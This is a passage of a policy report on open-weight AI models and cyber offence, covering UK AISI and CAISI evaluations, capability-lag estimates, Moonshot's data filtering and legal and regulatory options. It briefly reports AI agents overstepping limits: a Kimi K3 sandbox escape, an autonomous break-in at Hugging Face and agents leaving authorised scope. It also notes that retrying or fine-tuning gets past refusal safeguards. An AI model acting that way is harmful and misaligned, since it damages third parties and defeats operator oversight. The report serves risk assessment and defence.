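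Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so downloaded copies keep it. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which AISI says often easily reverses refusal training. AISI did not need to do this in its own tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a task, it complied after the evaluators tried again a few times. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June.

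Suppliers of computing power keep some control because the largest open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what a typical laptop has. Most users will therefore rent servers or pay a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. Attackers can choose a host that doesn't, or use a smaller model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, which won't restrain criminals even if it restrains businesses.

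### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how long attackers have to wait. It matched each open model with a closed model that had similar scores, and counted the months between their releases:

| Test | Open model | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
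| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that the best open model lags closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not the best closed model of its time.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability, using AISI's estimate that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months:

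frontier horizon ÷ open-model horizon = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

With a lag of 4 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open ones can. With a lag of 7 months, the ratio is about 2.8, and with the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would be 2.4 to 4.4 at the same doubling time. These ratios are approximate because progress comes in jumps. AISI warned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

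The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

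An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of completing every step. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled on the range because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long operation. It did not try to get the most out of the open models, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.

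CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall abilities those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Epoch AI, which published Barry's estimate, gives an average lag of four months for general ability since January 2026. So CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest the reverse for open models. The two organisations use different tests, and with so few models a single release can change the answer.

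According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh forecasts that open models will probably match Astra during 2027, based on AISI reporting of a 4-to-6-month lag. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put the match between January and March 2027, and Barry's longer lag would put it in March or April. These dates assume that open developers can repeat Astra's jump as quickly as they repeated earlier, smaller ones, though Haigh's forecast leaves room for them to take longer.

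### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 next. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it planned to publish the weights. The evaluators turned off the safeguards of the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks:

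| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| V8 flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, three months after a model first completed the range. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 2% to 40%, so the true rate could be very low, but it isn't zero.

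The lag is longer when measured by the average step reached. Kimi K3's average of 17 is close to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, which was about five months old. A single completion is a poor measure of the lag because a model can succeed once by luck. The gap is wider in the exploit results, where Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the spring and Kimi K3 did so on none.

Kimi K3 was much better at attacking a weak network than at exploiting a hardened browser. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That could be enough for many attackers. The criminal in the AWS case mostly succeeded against poorly protected networks.

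### Removing hacking material from the training data

If safeguards can't survive release, a developer can try to publish a model that never learned much about hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the text and the practice environments used in training, but kept the general coding material. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

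The comparison is well designed because the two versions differ mainly in the filtering. The filtered model failed 19% of the time, twice as often as the unfiltered one, so it scored 81% instead of 90.5%. But the previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

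There are two likely reasons the filter removed so little. First, hacking depends heavily on programming, and a model that reads code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. Second, the filter was applied too late. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter couldn't remove what the base had already learned, and filtering from the start might work better.

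The test also measured the model only as Moonshot trained it. An attacker who downloads the weights can train the model further on public hacking puzzles and their solutions, and may recover some of the lost points. The most important score would be the one the model gets after a determined person has spent, say, $10,000 on extra training.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This is a weak standard because the frontier includes closed models that only vetted users can use without safeguards. An open model as good as Astra would meet the standard, but releasing it would end the protection that OpenAI's restrictions provide.

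Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time, though it doesn't weaken the model. It is encouraging that two of the leading Chinese developers took some precaution even though no foreign government could order them to.

### What governments can use

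Governments can act against the person who attacks, against the company that supplies the AI, or against the spread of the technology. Most of the available measures do only one of these:

| Measure | Attacker who uses AI | Company that supplies the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse law | Yes | Only if it knowingly helps |
| Action against attack-for-hire services | Yes | Not usually |
| Export controls on intrusion software | In some cases | Rarely, and hardly ever for published weights |
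| EU code for general-purpose AI | No | Yes, including open-weight developers |
| White House review | No | Some closed models, voluntarily |
| California's SB 53 | No | Large developers |
| California's suit against OpenAI | No | OpenAI only |
| Manchester Compact | No | Not yet, since it is only a proposal |

#### Computer misuse and authorised testing

Most countries already make these attacks a crime. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to a computer and unauthorised acts meant to impair one, which covers denial of service. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also counts impairing a system's availability as damage. Neither law depends on who or what wrote the code, so someone who breaks into a network with an AI agent commits the same offence as someone who does it by hand.

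Authorised testing is legal mainly because the offences require a lack of authorisation. A penetration tester who has the owner's written permission and stays within the agreed scope doesn't commit them. This is harder to ensure with AI agents, which can go out of scope without their operator's knowledge. Researchers who look for flaws without being asked have less protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy isn't a defence in court.

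The British Act also makes it an offence to supply an "article", including data in electronic form, if the supplier intends it for computer crime or believes that someone will probably use it for that. Model weights are data, so the wording could in principle cover them, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove such a belief about a general-purpose model that millions of people use for ordinary work. It would be easier to prove for a model trained for hacking and advertised to criminals.

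These laws fit autonomous agents least well. The main offences require a person to know or intend something, and no person intended the break-in at Hugging Face.

#### Services sold as "stress testing"

A company may legitimately pay someone to flood its own website to see how it performs under heavy traffic. Attack-for-hire services say they sell this kind of testing, but they generally don't check that the customer owns the target. Police have acted against them anyway, and in 2021 a US jury convicted the operator of one, DownThem.

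Adding an AI assistant to such a service doesn't change the service's legal position, and might help the police. A customer who only clicks a button can claim to have been testing, but one who types out which shop should go offline, and when, has put the intent in writing, and the service may have stored it. Action against these services therefore covers the AI assistance they provide, but not advice a customer gets from an ordinary chatbot.

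#### Export controls

Since 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty states coordinate export controls, has covered systems specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software. After researchers complained that the rules blocked ordinary defensive work, members added exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for intrusion, although a model trained for offensive security might be. The arrangement also exempts software in the public domain, so a model usually needs no export licence once its developer has published the weights.

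Governments can go beyond Wassenaar. The US order of June 2026 tried to keep foreign nationals from using two hosted models, which is possible only because the company hosting a model can identify its users. China, which is not a member of Wassenaar, published its own draft rules in October. The Indian Express reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

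The Chinese draft could matter more than any Western rule, because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Its effect depends on whether regulators would count a general model that is good at finding flaws as a vulnerability-discovery tool. If they did, publishing the weights of a model like GLM-5.3 might need permission; otherwise, the rules would cover only specialised products.

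#### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers AI assistance most directly. It helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, tells developers to assess four risks. One is "cyber offence", which includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. This is close to this report's definition of uplift, combined with speed and scale.

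Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to meet them. The safety duties also apply to open-weight models in the most capable class. The duties cover models on the European market, but the Commission may find it hard to enforce a fine against a company with no European business. It also can't take back weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

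#### American measures

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the framework doesn't cover open models. This omission may matter less than it seems because CAISI can download and test an open model without the developer's cooperation, although a review that starts after release can only warn people.

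California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The law covers assistance to human attackers less well, because a model that helps a hacker steal the same $1 billion step by step doesn't clearly fit that part of the definition. Its strictest duties don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

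The state also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Because the suit is civil, the state can argue that OpenAI was careless without showing that anyone wanted the break-in. A win would make developers more careful with their own tests. It would do much less to settle whether a company is responsible when a customer uses its model for an attack, and it would have almost no bearing on strangers who run a published model on their own servers.

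#### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said that AI has reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These measures are not specific to hacking, but disclosure and independent checks could include cyber tests. The main attraction of the G20 is that it includes both the US and China, making it one of the few groups whose rules could apply to the makers of both the best closed models and the best open ones, though having both countries as members will also make agreement difficult.

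### Restricting release or hardening first

People who want to restrict open-weight releases point out that a release can't be undone, while a developer that turns out to have been too cautious can still publish later. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous abilities, as saying that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Their opponents reply that the abilities will spread anyway. A June analysis in Lawfare describes an attacker who let Claude do most of the technical work, and argues that the same attacker could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open model running on a local machine. In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, the guest contributor Aybars Tuncdogan compares the new models with Metasploit and other hacking tools of the 2000s. Both attackers and defenders used those tools, which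 became standard equipment. He thinks the period before defenders catch up is the dangerous one, and that adopting the new models quickly would reduce most of the short-term risk.

The comparison with Metasploit is reasonable for skilled teams but less so for everyone else. A small firm that never tested itself with Metasploit probably won't test itself with an AI agent either, but an attacker who once had to understand Metasploit may now only have to state a goal.

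Open models also help defenders directly, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's in July. Tuncdogan adds that a government can't easily send classified code to an outside company, so it needs models it can run itself. Restricting open release would hurt these users most, and they include some of the organisations that most need protection.

Part of the disagreement is about whether restrictions can work at all. American or British limits on open release would not bind Chinese developers, unless open models depend on closed ones, which is possible. Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government to consider restricting open models linked to unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs without permission). If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, better protection of closed models would put open models further behind closed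 ones. Both companies compete with open models, so they would gain from such a rule even if it did not improve security.

The other part is about how defenders would use the extra time. Suppose an organisation has 100 serious weaknesses and fixes 10% of those remaining each month. After 4 months it has about 66 left, and after 10 months about 35. If it fixes only 1% a month, it has about 96 left after 4 months and 90 after 10. The extra six months therefore let it fix about 31 more weaknesses at the faster rate, but only about 6 at the slower one. Delay and hardening work best together, and a government gains little from a delay if it doesn't also get organisations to fix their weaknesses.

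The NCSC's advice fits this view. According to Help Net Security, Haigh told organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and to assume until then that attackers may already have broken in. He also recommended tested backups and passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist. The hard part is getting thousands of organisations to apply them, which advice alone has not done in the past.

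In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, the RAND researchers Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) mostly recommend preparation. They advise governments to rehearse scenarios, recruit more AI expertise, make critical infrastructure more resilient and use AI in their own defences. They also offer questions to help officials choose among tools such as diplomacy, law enforcement and trade measures. The report predates the jumps in AI capability in 2026, but its recommendations depend little on how good a particular model is.

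Whatever governments choose, they need to know how much a given model helps attackers, and the rules above mostly don't make developers report it. Governments could require such a report before each release, but the delay and small sample in RAND's own trial show how hard that would be when many developers release a new model every few months. A realistic requirement would combine quick agent tests for every model with occasional human trials for the most capable ones. Developers would also have to report the success rate without AI, the cost per success and which safeguards were on.

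For a model whose weights will be public, the report should give results after testers have trained the model to stop refusing and trained it on hacking material. OpenAI can reasonably argue that ordinary customers never use Astra without its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because the first person to remove the safeguards can share the modified model with everyone else.
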